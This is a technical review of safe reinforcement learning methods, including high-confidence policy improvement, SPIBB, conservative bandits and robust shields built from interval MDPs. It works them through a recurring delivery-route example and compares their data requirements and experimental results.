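### Deploying only what passes a test

A designer who can't run trials can test a new policy on logged data before using it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum return, such as the baseline policy's, and an error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy whose return is below that minimum is at most δ.

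The algorithm uses one fifth of the log to search for the most promising policy, then tests that single candidate on the four fifths it held out. If a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return reaches the required minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use. The split is necessary because a search that tested many policies on the same data would eventually find one that passed by luck.

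The log shows what happened under the baseline, so the algorithm has to reweight it. *Importance sampling* multiplies the return of each logged run by

π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁) × π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂) × …

where π_b is the baseline. Runs that the new policy would produce more often count for more, and the average is an unbiased estimate of its return.

These weights can become enormous. Under the delivery baseline, a day with ten uses of route B has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. To evaluate the policy "always B", importance sampling gives such a day a weight of 10²⁰ and every other day a weight of 0, so a realistic log is useless for this purpose. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that such methods need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of a run.

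The deliveries don't affect each other, so the designer can treat each one as a separate run. Twenty deliveries then have a weight of 100, and the other 1,980 have a weight of 0. Even if all 2,000 are used for the test, a t-test gives "always B" a 95% lower bound of about −16 per delivery, compared with about 1 for the baseline, so the algorithm keeps the baseline. "Always B" would pass only after roughly 700,000 deliveries without harm, which would take almost two centuries.

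Thomas and colleagues offer a strict test and two approximate ones, the t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies. The approximate tests usually need less data, but they seem risky when harm is rare. Suppose a separate trial uses route B twenty times without harm. All twenty returns are 2, so the sample has no spread and the t-test gives a lower bound of 2, although p could easily be 0.05. The strict test allows for outcomes missing from the sample, and its bound is below −20.

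In Mountain Car, a standard problem where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the strict test allowed a first improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with a search less prone to overfitting. A version that collects new data as it goes, combined with the bootstrap, needed as few as 50 runs. A policy was wrongly declared safe in at most 0.6% of trials, well below the permitted 5%. Thomas and colleagues also tried conservative policy iteration on a small gridworld (a maze of squares). To make a single change, it would have needed more runs than their whole experiment covered.

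*High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy over repeated improvements is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. If δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues avoid importance weights by building a model of the environment from the log, using each transition's observed frequency as its estimated probability. Ordinary policy optimization in such a model often goes wrong where the baseline rarely tried an action, because one or two lucky outcomes can make the action look excellent. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), therefore copies the baseline in those places.

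Let N(s, a) be the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and N∧ a threshold that the designer chooses.

1. Mark every action with N(s, a) < N∧ as uncertain.
2. Evaluate the current policy in the estimated model, starting with the baseline.
3. In each state, keep the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value, a*.
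4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

In symbols, step 3 is

- π′(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if N(s, a) < N∧
- π′(a* | s) = Σ π_b(a′ | s), summed over all actions a′ with N(s, a′) ≥ N∧
- π′(a | s) = 0 for the other well-sampled actions

If the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is uncertain, the new policy keeps 0.2 for the third and gives 0.8 to the better of the other two. The baseline's role is similar to that of the mentor whom a pessimistic agent asks for help, except that SPIBB uses a stored policy and needs no person.

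Laroche and colleagues tested this caution in a gridworld with 25 states. They generated 100,000 logs and measured the average return of the worst 1% of the resulting policies. The ordinary learner beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often learned catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large logs. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1%, with a slight exception for low thresholds and logs of ten runs.

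In randomly generated environments with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe by this measure. With a bad baseline, the ordinary learner was also safe, and SPIBB was too conservative when the logs were small. On a simulated helicopter task, a neural-network version of SPIBB achieved a higher average return than the baseline, while the ordinary network achieved a lower one. This version estimates counts from the distance between states, so the guarantee for finite MDPs doesn't apply to it.

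A variant that can also lower the probability of uncertain actions, but never raise it, did better still in most tests, though it has no proof of safety. Its better results make sense for an agent whose rare actions tend to be bad. In the delivery example, however, the variant might stop taking route B, which the baseline takes occasionally, and so stop learning about it.

### Why a tight guarantee needs so much data

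For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V_max / (1 − γ) · √[(2 / N∧) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ)] − G

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible absolute return, and G is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model.

In the 25-state gridworld, returns lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.95, and there are four actions. With δ = 0.05 and N∧ = 20, one of the thresholds used in the experiments, the formula allows a loss of about 128. No loss can exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out, even though the policies did well. To bring ζ down to 0.1 without relying on G, N∧ would have to be about 33 million for every action in every state that the agent changes.

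Several factors determine this number. Halving the permitted loss requires four times as much data, as with most estimates of averages. A small error in a transition probability can affect the agent repeatedly over a horizon of about 1 / (1 − γ) = 20 steps, and the required count includes the square of that horizon as a factor. The estimates must also be accurate enough for all states and actions at once. The factor 2^|S| accounts for errors in every possible set of next states and makes the logarithm grow in proportion to the number of states.

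*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a newer bound in which the logarithm contains |S|² instead of 2^|S|. With this bound, the gridworld needs about 18 million samples per action instead of 33 million, and the reduction is much larger in big environments. The paper also notes that practitioners usually set N∧ by hand because the theoretical values are too large.

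They further reduce the data needed by pooling it. If an engineer knows that the same component fails with the same probability in many states, the algorithm can count all its uses together without knowing that probability. The algorithm can also remove actions that can't be optimal for any values of the unknown probabilities. Together, these techniques made SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude in their tests. Removing actions wouldn't help the delivery agent, because either route could be the better one, given that route B is worth 2 if nothing goes wrong and −48 if something does.

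Including harm in the reward also increases the amount of data needed. It raises the largest absolute reward of a delivery from 2 to 48, and the required number of samples grows with the square of V_max. The same guarantee, with the same absolute margin, therefore needs 576 times as many samples. A designer who treats harm as very serious needs far more data to get any guarantee from the method.

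### The delivery agent with two thresholds

The delivery example also needs pooled counts. Ordinary SPIBB would treat the first delivery of the day, the second and so on as separate states, with about two uses of route B in each. Since p is the same for every delivery, the designer can pool all twenty uses.

With N∧ = 7, both routes have enough data. The log contains no harm, so the estimated value of route B is 2 against 1 for route A, and the new policy always takes route B. With N∧ = 25, route B is uncertain, so the new policy keeps the baseline's 1% for route B and gives the other 99% to route A. This is the same as the baseline.

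| Policy | Daily return if p = 0.01 | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N∧ = 7: always route B | 15 | −5 | −130 |
| N∧ = 25: same as the baseline | 10.05 | 9.85 | 8.6 |

If p = 0.05, the lower threshold turns a return of almost 10 into a loss of 5. A single harm event in the log would have lowered the estimate for route B to −0.5 and kept the agent on route A, but at that value of p, twenty uses in a row are harmless 36% of the time. A threshold of 7 is therefore far too low to support a claim of 95% confidence.

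The higher threshold protects the agent only for a while. The baseline still uses route B about once every ten days, so the updated log reaches 25 uses after about fifty days. If p = 0.05, there is a 77% probability that all five new uses are harmless, in which case the agent switches entirely to route B. SPIBB's threshold is based on how often an action appears in the log, but a rare and severe outcome needs many more observations than a common and mild one. A designer who knows this can raise the threshold, but the agent then takes longer to switch if route B is in fact a good choice.

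The guardrail never collected more data about route B, whereas SPIBB's baseline does so incidentally because it occasionally takes that route.

### Exploring without falling behind

A learner can also explore on purpose while keeping its losses within limits. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this in a *bandit*, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions and its choices don't affect later situations. At every moment t, the expected reward collected so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default action would have earned:

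μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀

Here μ(a) is the expected reward of action a, μ₀ is the expected reward of the default, and the difference between the two sides is the agent's *budget*. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, which the agent can use to try actions that may turn out worse.

The Conservative UCB algorithm starts from a common learning rule that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Before taking that action, it recalculates the budget using the lowest plausible rewards. If the result would be negative, it takes the default action instead. The constraint then holds throughout with a chosen, high probability.

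Suppose the delivery agent's default is always route A and α is 0.1. The log gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.139 for p, so a use of route B might be worth as little as −4.95. The agent must use route A 59 times, for a little under six days, before it can afford one use of route B. Each harmless use improves the estimate and makes the next one cheaper. If none causes harm, about 560 uses of route A pay for all the exploration the agent needs, and after roughly two months the budget no longer holds it back. (As before, repeated checks would need a somewhat stricter confidence limit.)

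However, the agent learns by risking harm. By the time the budget stops mattering, it has used route B about 33 times, and if p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of those uses caused harm is 82%.

A simpler algorithm would use the default until it had enough budget for the whole experiment. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it. They also prove that some added term is unavoidable. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that, in practice, a related early algorithm often plays the default for a very long time before it explores, and proposes a tighter calculation of the budget.

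How much the agent can use route B also depends on the form of the constraint. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the reward the agent actually receives instead of its expected value. To be certain of meeting it, the delivery agent would have to use route A 489 times before first using route B, because a single use of route B can bring a reward of −48. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), each round must separately yield at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so extra reward from earlier rounds can't make up for a later shortfall. With α = 0.1, the delivery agent could then use route B only by choosing between the routes at random, with at most a 1.7% chance of choosing B.

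In an MDP, going back to the baseline may not restore the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an exploratory action can leave the agent in a state the baseline would never have reached. Suppose an accident damages the van, so that route A earns only 0.5 per delivery from then on. Had the agent always used route A, it would still be earning 1. With α = 0.1, each use of route A now reduces the budget by 0.4 instead of adding 0.1.

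Garcelon and colleagues compare the total expected reward of all the policies the agent has used with what the baseline would have earned from the start. They reject a constraint on actual rewards because even the best policy could break it through bad luck. Before each phase of learning, their algorithm computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of its reward. It uses the policy only if the constraint would still hold under that estimate, and otherwise runs the baseline.

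The main analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, whatever policy it follows, so the damaged van would have to be repaired eventually. The analysis therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, which many designers care about most.

### A safe baseline and a price for harm

All these methods can prevent harm only if the baseline is safe and the reward includes a suitable penalty for harm.

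*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls the first assumption critical to SPIBB, and adds a shield to policy improvement so that the result no longer depends on that assumption alone. If the delivery baseline used route B half the time and p were 0.05, it would cause one harm event every four days on average. A policy that behaved the same way would pass every test in this section, and SPIBB would copy the baseline exactly wherever the log had too little data.

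The penalty for harm determines which changes count as improvements. If the penalty for a harm event were 10 instead of 50, route B would be worth 1.5 per delivery at p = 0.05. Moving every delivery to route B would then raise the daily return from about 10 to 15, and the change would pass even a perfectly accurate test, although expected harm would rise from 0.005 to 0.5 events a day.

For p = 0.05, the two routes are equal at a penalty of 20, which is also the multiplier that Lagrangian training has to find to meet the designer's harm limit. Here the designer has to set the penalty instead of the limit, and the resulting amount of harm depends on p, which nobody knows.

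## Shields computed from data

In the earlier shield calculations, the designer knew p exactly. The log of twenty harmless uses isn't enough to determine p, but it limits how large p is likely to be. The designer can give each unknown probability a range and compute the shield for the worst values in those ranges. An MDP with such ranges is an *interval MDP*, which is one kind of *robust MDP*, a model with a set of possible transition probabilities for each action.

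### From a log to a shield

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses intervals of this kind. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For each action in each state, estimate the probability of each next state from the log.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate.
3. Combine the intervals into an interval MDP.
4. For each action, find the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals allow, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards.
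5. Block every action whose worst-case risk is above a threshold θ.

The width of the intervals comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963. If the log contains N uses of an action, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of a given outcome is within

η = √[ln(2/δ) / 2N]

of its observed frequency.

All the intervals have to be right at once, so the method divides the total permitted error by the number of transitions in the model. The intervals widen slowly as the number of transitions grows, because η depends on δ only through its logarithm. With a million transitions instead of one, each action has to be tried about 5.6 times as often to get the same width at 90% confidence.

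Step 4 takes some care, because the probabilities of an action's outcomes must add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Risk from there on | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | 0 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Risky state | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harm | 1 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.15 |

To find the worst case, the algorithm first gives each outcome its lowest probability, which adds up to 0.66. It then gives the remaining 0.34 to the most harmful outcomes first, up to their upper limits. The worst-case risk is 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.275. Using the upper limit for both harmful outcomes would give 0.30, but this is impossible because adding the safe state's lower limit would bring the total probability to at least 1.05. In a longer task, the algorithm repeats this calculation for all states until the risks stop changing. Standard software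 for checking probabilistic models can run this algorithm.

If the true probabilities all lie inside their intervals, the true model is one of the candidates, so an action's true risk is at most its worst-case risk across the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every state and action.

### The limit on route B

Route B has only two outcomes, so its worst case is the upper limit on p. The table shows this limit at 90% confidence, then the total number of harmless uses (including the twenty in the log) needed to lower it to 0.05 or to 0.04, the most the designer tolerates per delivery.

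| Method | Limit from the log | Uses for 0.05 | Uses for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 0.27 | 600 | 937 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 0.24 | 461 | 720 |
| Exact binomial, two-sided | 0.14 | 59 | 74 |
| Exact binomial, one-sided | 0.11 | 45 | 57 |
| Plausible set with three theories | 0.05 | 8 | 95 |

A two-sided interval splits the permitted error between its two ends. Shields generally need both ends, as the example with three outcomes showed, but route B needs only a one-sided limit.

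The exact one-sided limit at 90% confidence is the largest p for which twenty harmless uses in a row still have at least a 10% probability. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.1 gives p = 0.109. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little a rare event varies from sample to sample, so its interval has the same width whether the log contains no harm events or ten.

This difference grows as harm gets rarer. The one-sided exact method needs about 2,300 harmless uses to bring the limit down to 0.001, while two-sided Hoeffding needs about 1.5 million. The shielding paper notes that tighter intervals are possible but uses Hoeffding because it is simple.

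Its implementation also centres the interval on an estimate that includes imaginary observations. With four imaginary observations of each outcome, which seems to be the setting in two of its tests, the estimate of p after the log would be 4/28 instead of 0, and the upper limit would be 0.42. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly hold for an interval around this shifted estimate. When harm is rare, though, the shift makes the shield more cautious.

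### Confidence intervals and plausible sets

The interval shield and the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues use the same basic argument. Each constructs a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence, then takes the prediction of greatest harm from any model in the set.

The harm bound is lower here because the prior allows only three values of p. Once the log makes p = 0.30 implausible, the next value down is 0.05. The exact method must also account for all the values in between. If p were 0.10, for example, twenty harmless uses in a row would still have a probability of 12%, so the log does not rule out that value.

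Suppose the designer adds a fourth theory, p = 0.10, and gives it a prior of 0.1 taken from the leading theory. Its posterior after the log is 0.023, enough to enter the plausible set for δ = 0.1, and the harm bound doubles to 0.10. If the designer considers a hundred theories with equal priors, p = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the bound is 0.23, well above both exact limits. The figure of 0.05 therefore comes mainly from the designer's assumptions, and the plausible set does not use the log more efficiently.

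If those assumptions are wrong, more data may not help. Suppose p is really 0.10 and the designer considers only the original three theories. As the log grows, the posterior concentrates on 0.05, the theory closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the bound stays at half the true risk. The exact limit would still converge to 0.10.

The last column of the table shows that the three-theory bound can also be the stricter one. It can't take any value between 0.01 and 0.05, so it falls below 0.04 only after 95 harmless uses, while the one-sided exact limit does so after 57.

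The plausible set does have an advantage when the designer keeps checking the log. Its guarantee holds at all times with a single δ, whereas each confidence limit in the table is for a log whose length the designer chose in advance. The all-times guarantee is partly why the bound with a hundred theories is so high.

A theory can also describe how risks are connected. Suppose a bridge that causes harm in 5% of crossings is on either route B or a third route, C, but the designer doesn't know which. An agent that takes B and C once each has a 0.05 probability of harm, whichever theory is true. An interval MDP has an upper limit of at least 0.05 for each route and uses the worst case for each separately, so its worst-case risk is at least 0.0975.

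However, treating each action separately makes the worst case easy to compute. The algorithm only has to sort the possible next states by risk and assign probabilities to them, as described above. Bengio and colleagues have to search for a single theory of the whole environment, and they expect that search to be difficult.

As with SPIBB, treating each delivery of the day as a separate state would waste the small log. With the permitted error divided among the ten deliveries, the one-sided exact limit for each would be 0.90, so the calculations here again pool all twenty uses.

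### A shield inside policy improvement

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines the shield with SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever the log has too little data. It changes SPIBB in two ways:

- It removes blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed actions.
- It treats blocked actions as uncertain however often they appear in the log. The new policy therefore copies their probability from the shielded baseline, where it is 0.

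In the delivery example, SPIBB with a threshold of seven uses moved every delivery to route B. A shield with a limit of 0.04 per delivery blocks route B under every method in the table, so the agent always takes route A and earns 10. But the shielded baseline no longer includes the occasional uses of route B that slowly added to the log, so if p is really 0.01, the agent won't find out.

The paper tested shielded and ordinary SPIBB on four simulated tasks. It also tested a second algorithm, DUIPI, which subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with uncertain outcomes. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, and the paper reports the average return and the average of the ten worst runs.

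| Task | States | Risk threshold θ | Share of baseline choices made at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken, a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Simplified Pac-Man with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 | 50% |

With small logs, the shielded versions earned higher returns on average, and their advantage was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run for every log size. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions tended to reach similar returns, so the shield hardly hindered learning in these tasks.

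In Frozen Lake, small logs led to shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. These policies don't meet the shield's formal requirement, which is to reach the goal without falling into a hole. The shield can permit them because it checks only that meeting the requirement is still possible after each action.

These results are encouraging, but the tests favoured the shield in some respects. SPIBB is designed for a safe baseline, but the baselines here made at least half their choices at random. The shield also received information that ordinary SPIBB doesn't use: which states are unsafe, which are goals and which transitions are possible. The paper uses the return to measure safety, because only unsafe states had negative rewards. A negative average return shows that a policy sometimes causes harm, but the risk can exceed θ even when the average is positive.

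The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action with a worst-case risk below θ. If a state has none, the implementation allows the least risky action and any others with similar risk, a fallback the theorem doesn't cover. In a model with a million transitions, an action that could lead straight to an unsafe state would have to appear about 84,000 times in the logs before its worst-case risk fell below a threshold of 0.01. The shield therefore probably used the fallback often on small Pac-Man logs.

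Larger logs made the shielded baseline worse in some tasks. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold, including some that wider intervals had excluded. A threshold of 0.2 that is strict for a very cautious estimate can be lenient for an accurate one.

Like the shield with a fixed margin, this shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken. With θ = 0.2 and the two-sided exact limit of 0.14, it would allow route B for all ten deliveries.

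### A daily limit under every possible model

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole run instead. They extend the shield in which the agent declares how it will divide its permitted risk q among the possible next states. The average of the declared risks must now stay within q under every set of probabilities P that the data leave open:

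max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q

As before, the agent can't declare a risk lower than the minimum it can achieve from a state, but that minimum is now calculated for the worst case. If the agent chooses randomly between actions, the condition applies to the average over its choices.

This shield is provably *sound* and *optimal* for the set of models. Sound means that any policy that follows the rule stays within the limit under every model in the set. Optimal means that the shield allows every policy that does this, although the agent may lose a little return if the shield uses upper bounds on the lowest achievable risks. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because the agent declares its risks in advance.

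Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. In the delivery example, the two-sided interval's upper limit on p is 0.139. If the daily risk limit is 0.1, the agent can't be allowed to use route B once with certainty, but it may do so with a probability of 0.1 / 0.139, or 72%. It then earns an average of 10.72 a day, compared with 10.37 using Hoeffding's limit. After 57 harmless uses in total, it may use route B twice every day and earn 12, as much as with a shield given the true value, p = 0.05.

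The shield is optimal only for the models consistent with the data. If p is really 0.01, an agent that always uses route B has a 0.096 probability of harm over the day, which is within the limit, and earns 20. The shield can allow this policy only when the upper limit on p is below 0.0105. Safe policies that almost reach the limit on harm need the most data to certify, and because 0.0105 is so close to the true value of p, certifying this one would typically take more than 100,000 uses of route B.

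Another theorem bounds the loss of return compared with the best safe policy for the true model. The bound shrinks as the intervals narrow, but it can be very loose. For undiscounted returns, the general upper estimate for one of its terms grows exponentially with the number of states.

The tests used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs, and Pac-Man. For each action in each state, the researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator and built a shield with 95% confidence. They compared it with a shield built from the true probabilities and with one built from the observed frequencies as if they were exact.

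The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but it frequently exceeded the permitted risk when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The interval shield met the limit in the tests wherever one could be built. It earned less at first, but its results approached those of the fully informed shield as the number of samples grew. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy could meet the limit in the worst case, and there was no shield to test.

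The tests provide little evidence about small risks, however, so the guarantee rests mainly on the proof. Four of the six tasks permitted a violation probability of 0.5. The researchers evaluated safety on 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were free of violations, the one-sided 90% upper confidence limit on the risk would be about 0.05, and one task required a risk of at most 0.01.

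The sampling would also be unacceptable outside a simulator. The gridworld has 225 states and five actions, so taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair requires 22.5 million samples. If a designer sampled route B 20,000 times in the real world and p were 0.05, the sampling would cause about a thousand harm events.

*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) presents a method that needs no declarations. It allows as many actions as possible in each state while ensuring that the requirement holds for any choice among them and any probabilities within the intervals. With an upper limit of 0.05 on p and a daily limit of 0.1, it would open route B for two deliveries and close it for the other eight. Because these are fixed in advance, the agent couldn't skip route B on one of the two and take it on one of the eight instead. The paper tests the method on four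 sets of problems but leaves its use as a shield for learning agents to future work.

### Updating the shield while the agent works

A designer can also recompute the shield as the log grows. Such an *adaptive shield* starts strict and becomes more permissive if the new data are reassuring, but this works only if the current shield lets the agent collect such data.

Under the daily limit of 0.1, it does. The agent starts by using route B on about 72% of days. If it uses all the risk it is allowed and no harm occurs, after about a month it is certain to use route B twice a day. By then it has used route B 37 more times. If p is 0.05, there is an 85% chance that at least one of those uses causes harm, so most runs would take longer.

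With a limit of 0.04 on each delivery, the shield blocks route B completely. As with the guardrail, recomputing the shield with data from new uses of route A doesn't change this. The shield treats dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones the same way, because both have a high upper bound on the probability of harm.

To gather data on route B, the agent could occasionally ignore the shield. If it does so for 5% of deliveries and picks a route at random each time, it will use route B about once every four days. If all those uses are harmless, the one-sided exact limit falls below 0.04 after about 150 days. The shield's guarantee doesn't apply to these exploratory choices.

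The designer could also use the lower end of the interval and allow every action that might be safe enough. This encourages exploration but blocks an action only after strong evidence of danger. The lower end for route B is now 0. After ten more uses, it would exceed 0.04 only if at least four of them had caused harm.

Each time the designer recomputes the shield, there is another chance that the intervals miss the true values. If the designer recomputes it weekly for a year and wants 90% confidence that all 52 versions are correct, a simple method is to divide the permitted error by 52. Reaching a given upper limit then takes about 2.3 times as many harmless uses as it would for a single version.

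### What the designer still has to know

Bengio and colleagues compare their work with probabilistic shielding and write that "our bounds do not require knowledge of the true model". This difference distinguishes their harm bound from the shield of Jansen and colleagues, which takes the transition probabilities as given, but not from the newer shields, which estimate those probabilities and allow for the error in the estimates.

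The newer shields still need other knowledge about the environment. The designer has to list the states that matter for safety and say which are unsafe, and the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. Shielded SPIBB also needs the graph of possible transitions, though not their probabilities. If the graph omits the possibility that route B causes harm, the interval MDP gives that harm a probability of exactly 0, and the shield always allows the route.

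Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not need the graph if the designer knows a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Suppose nobody knows whether route B can cause harm, but if it can, p is at least 0.01. After 299 harmless uses, the lower limit on the probability of a harmless delivery exceeds 0.99. With 90% confidence, this rules out a harmful outcome with a probability of 0.01 or more, so the designer can remove that outcome from the graph. Without a minimum probability, no number of harmless uses could prove that harm is impossible.

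The harm bound needs neither a list of states nor this graph. Its theories can make predictions from the whole history. However, one of the theories must be true, and in a complicated environment, writing down a set that includes the true one may require as much knowledge as drawing the graph. The designer must also provide data that are informative about harm, a problem that Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

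The two approaches can therefore fail for different reasons. Suppose route B is dangerous only when the van's brakes are worn, and the state doesn't include brake wear. If all twenty uses in the log were with new brakes, the interval for p describes only those conditions and may be far too low a year later. More data from the first month would narrow the interval without fixing this. The plausible set will keep a theory with brake wear as a hidden cause as long as the data don't discredit it, but only if the designer thought to include that theory.

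## Experiments that compare the methods

Bengio and colleagues tested their harm bounds in a simulated bandit where high rewards are dangerous. The agent chooses among ten actions, or arms, up to 25 times per episode. If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The setup imitates situations where what a user wants to maximize, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

### The exploding bandit

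Each arm has some of ten possible features, and the agent can see which. Some features are rewarded, but the agent can't see which. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each actual reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A theory is one of the 1,024 possible sets of rewarded features.

Every episode has new arms and a new list, and each feature has an even chance of yielding reward. The limit E is the expected value of the highest average reward among the ten arms, about 4.1. This setup determines each arm's risk.

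| Average reward of the arm | Share of all arms | Harm probability of one use | Harm probability of 25 uses | Expected total reward from using only this arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.001 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.017 | 0.35 | 41 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.97 | 22 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.45 | nearly 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.81 | nearly 1 | 6 |

Over a whole episode, choosing an arm with an average reward of 2 gives the highest total reward, because arms with higher averages soon explode. The agent, however, considers only the expected reward of its next action, choosing at random but favouring the arms that it expects to give the most reward. A good guardrail can therefore increase the agent's total reward as well as protect it.

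Bengio and colleagues compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes. Each assigns every arm a probability of harm and rejects the arms above a threshold C. The first uses the true probability, which would not be available in practice. The second uses the average over the posterior, the third uses the cautious theory for independent data, and the fourth uses the plausible set with various values of α. An episode ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

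The guardrail that used the true probability of harm almost eliminated explosions when C was small, but not when C was 0.1. At that threshold it accepts arms with an average reward of up to 2, and using such an arm 25 times carries a 35% risk of an explosion. The guardrail that used the posterior average also prevented explosions when C was small, but it allowed many when C was larger. The agent generally earned less with it than with the guardrail that used the true probability.

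The results for the plausible set depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few arms and the bandit often exploded. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the bandit rarely exploded but earned little reward. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

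The first step of an episode shows why a small α is so restrictive. Before the agent has seen any reward, all 1,024 theories are equally probable. If α is below 1/1,024, the plausible set contains all of them, including the theory that all ten features add to the reward. With C = 0.1, the guardrail then accepts only arms with at most two features. In 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent acts. The posterior average accepts arms with up to four features and rejects all ten arms in only about 1% of episodes. At this point, the cautious theory for independent data is as strict as the plausible set, which is consistent with the finding that it was similarly conservative overall.

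The theorem requires an α below about 0.0001 for 90% confidence, so every setting with that guarantee has this problem. When α is above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. For the intermediate values that performed well, the harm bound is therefore probably only a rule of thumb.

The test was also unlikely to show a benefit from the harm bound, because Bengio and colleagues drew the lists of rewarded features from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. When the prior is right, there is no error for extra caution to offset, and the experiment didn't test a wrong prior.

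A separate test measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the bound was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall success rate came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less. Someone who checks only a guardrail's average success rate could easily miss the low bounds on the more dangerous arms.

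### A shield with the true probabilities

The bandit experiment did not include a constrained learner. Developers of shields have compared their own methods with constrained learners in four other experiments, and the results depend heavily on the information the shield was given in advance.

The shield that makes the agent declare its future risk had the most information from the start. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gave it the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. They trained an agent with PPO under this shield and compared it with ordinary PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and CPO. The other three methods had to learn about danger from experience.

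| Task | States relevant to safety | Permitted probability of a violation | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Small gridworld with bombs | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Large gridworld with bombs | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout, and it earned the maximum reward of 1, or very close to it, in the gridworlds and on the bridge. The two constrained methods also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither learned to earn a good reward in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that such methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict.

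The shield slowed learning a little compared with ordinary PPO, but considerably on the bridge, where the shielded agent had to find a safe way round. Ordinary PPO learned almost at once to take the direct route, which is too dangerous.

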